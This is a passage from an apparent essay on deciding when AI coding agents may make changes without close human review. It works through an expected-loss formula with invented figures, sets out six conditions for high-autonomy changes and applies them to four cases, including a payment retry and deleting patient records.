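To decide which changes deserve the most attention, a team can estimate what each one is likely to cost:

expected loss = *p*(1 − *d*)[*rR* + (1 − *r*)*U*]

Here *p* is the chance that the change has a fault, *d* the chance that the checks catch it, and *r* the chance that rollback works. *R* is the harm from a failure the team can recover from, and *U* the harm from one it cannot. A change does harm only if it has a fault and the checks miss it, so the chance of harm is *p*(1 − *d*). The part in square brackets is the average harm when that happens.

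Suppose 5% of changes have a fault, the checks catch 80% of faults, a recoverable failure costs $10,000 and an irrecoverable one costs $2 million. If rollback works 99% of the time, the expected loss is

0.05 × 0.2 × [(0.99 × $10,000) + (0.01 × $2,000,000)] = $299

If rollback works only half the time, the expected loss rises to $10,050 with the same code and checks. To bring it back to $299 by improving the checks alone, the team would have to catch 99.4% of faults.

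The team still has to compare these losses with the alternatives. Suppose an engineer who knows the system introduces faults as often as the agent, but her knowledge helps the team catch 90% of them. Her time costs $800 and the agent costs $50.

| Who makes the change | Total cost if rollback works 99% of the time | Total cost if it works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $349 | $10,100 |
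| Engineer | $950 | $5,825 |

The agent is cheaper as long as rollback works more than about 93% of the time. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly expect, without giving figures, that the cost of monitoring an agent properly may make a person the cheaper choice for critical work.

Making no change also costs money, and the cost grows with time. If the change would bring in $100 a week, the agent's version pays for itself in about three and a half weeks with reliable rollback, but in nearly two years with unreliable rollback. If the change closes a security flaw that carries a 1% weekly chance of a $1 million break-in, each week's delay costs an average of $10,000. In that case, the engineer's version would be better than waiting a week, even with unreliable rollback.

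These figures are invented. A real team can estimate its own only roughly, using planted faults for *d*, rollback drills for *r*, and the faults it has found in similar changes for *p*, with an allowance for those it missed. Drills will probably make *r* look too high, because everyone in a drill knows there is a fault. A real fault that has passed every check may do damage for weeks before anyone looks for it.

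### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each change separately, but a team can lose its understanding of a system gradually over many changes. Suppose that 500 unread changes have made the team less able to recover the system, so *r* has fallen from 99% to 95%. The next change has an expected loss of $1,095 instead of $299, even if the agent and the checks are as good as ever. The earlier changes caused this increase, but the formula did not count it against any of them. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure "ratchet delegation upward". It recommends recording what the team has delegated and how well it went, and making it normal to give work back to people.

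Expected losses also don't show whether faults are likely to occur together. If a shop makes 1,000 changes a year with an expected loss of $299 each, the expected total is $299,000 whether or not the faults are related. About ten faults would get past the checks. A team could probably deal with ten unrelated failures over a year, but if all ten came from the same mistaken assumption about the bank, they might appear on the same busy day. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar danger across the economy if everyone relies on a few models. A shop with $1 million in reserve also might not survive a $2 million loss, however low its average losses are.

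The formula also gives a lost dollar the same weight whoever loses it. The shop benefits from a faster checkout, but customers who have never heard of the agent may pay twice. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* objects to a policy of "ship fast and observe" because users suffer the failures that result from the team's speed. It suggests recording how people use a system and replaying that use in an isolated copy, so that failures happen there first.

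Developers do not seem to approve AI agents' actions more carefully when lives or health are at stake. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 people worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

### Conditions for a justified high-autonomy change

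The formula and its omissions suggest six conditions for letting a change take effect without close inspection.

1. Someone accountable for the system can say what the change must achieve and what it must never do.
2. A check that does not share the agent's assumptions would probably catch the serious faults.
3. The agent's permissions limit the damage, and the team has shown that it can notice and reverse a failure of this kind in time.
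4. The expected total cost is lower than that of having a person make the change, and lower than that of waiting.
5. The change does not expose outsiders to serious harm that they have not accepted and that money cannot put right.
6. The team keeps enough knowledge to repair the system when the agent cannot.

The first condition replaces the requirement that the approver understand the code. The approver of a change to the payment service must still know, among other things, that a slow reply from the bank must never lead to a second charge. If a large change fails these conditions, parts of it may still pass. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone or something can verify each part.

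Developers already want some of these protections. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers they coded, developers asked for more reliable agents. In 59%, they asked for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of what agents are doing, or ways to undo it. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy respondents currently gave agents, while differences between activities explained only 2%. A team that adopted the six conditions would therefore probably have to have some developers give agents less autonomy and others more.

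### Four test cases

The table applies the formula to four changes, again with invented figures.

| Change | *p* | *d* | *r* | *R* | *U* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling on a help page | 2% | 50% | 99.9% | $20 | $1,000 | $0.21 |
| Update a library with a known security flaw | 4% | 90% | 98% | $5,000 | $200,000 | $36 |
| Cut the payment retry wait to 2 seconds | 30% | 10% | 90% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $5,130 |
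| Delete old patient records | 1% | 90% | 80% | $20,000 | $5 million | $1,016 |

Letting an agent correct text with high autonomy is justified if it can edit only the help text. A person could easily read one correction, so delegation saves little time until the agent has 3,000 pages to correct. The type of page matters more than the size of the edit. Changing "once" to "twice" in the instructions for a medicine could seriously hurt someone, so a person should check that edit.

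A team updating a dependency has probably never read the library, so it would be odd to demand that it understand every line of the update. It needs tests of the features that use the library, a staged release and a practised rollback. If the flaw the update fixes carries a 0.5% weekly chance of a $400,000 break-in, the expected loss from waiting is $2,000 a week, far more than the $36 expected loss from the update. A small security fix from a known publisher can therefore go ahead without close inspection. A person should review a major new version that changes how the library behaves.

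The update itself may also be malicious. In March 2024, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in new versions of XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer. The attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in the tool's test files. Rolling back an update cannot undo the theft of secrets, so the agent should first try updates on a system that holds none. Routine updates are less urgent, so the team can also wait a few days before installing them in case someone else finds a problem.

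**Payment retry.** The change fails in the form the shop made it, because the tests assumed that the bank replied quickly and nobody involved in the approval could say what a shorter wait must never cause. If the shop tested with the bank's real delay and compared payments with orders every night, *d* might rise to 95% and *r* to 99%, which would cut the expected loss to $164. The test would also reject the 2-second wait. With those checks, the shop could reasonably adopt the advance plan described earlier and let the agent choose a wait within its limits. Customers would still bear some risk, but the shop could refund any double charge and pay any bank fees it caused.

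Deleting patient records carries a lower expected loss than the original retry change, but the case for close human inspection is much stronger. A missing record could lead to an injury that no payment would put right, and the patients have not agreed to that risk. The clinic usually loses little by waiting another week. It also cannot rely on a permanent backup, because the deletion is meant to get rid of the data. Hiding the records for 30 days first would help, but a doctor who could not see a patient's allergy then might still prescribe the wrong drug.

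Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task. For high-stakes fields such as healthcare, they recommend access that lasts only as long as the task, with mandatory human approval where appropriate. The agents on the healthcare platform described earlier had no access to live patient data. An agent could still help by drafting the deletion rule, running it on a copy and listing the records it would remove. Someone who knows how long the clinic must keep each type of record should check the list with a clinician before anyone deletes anything.
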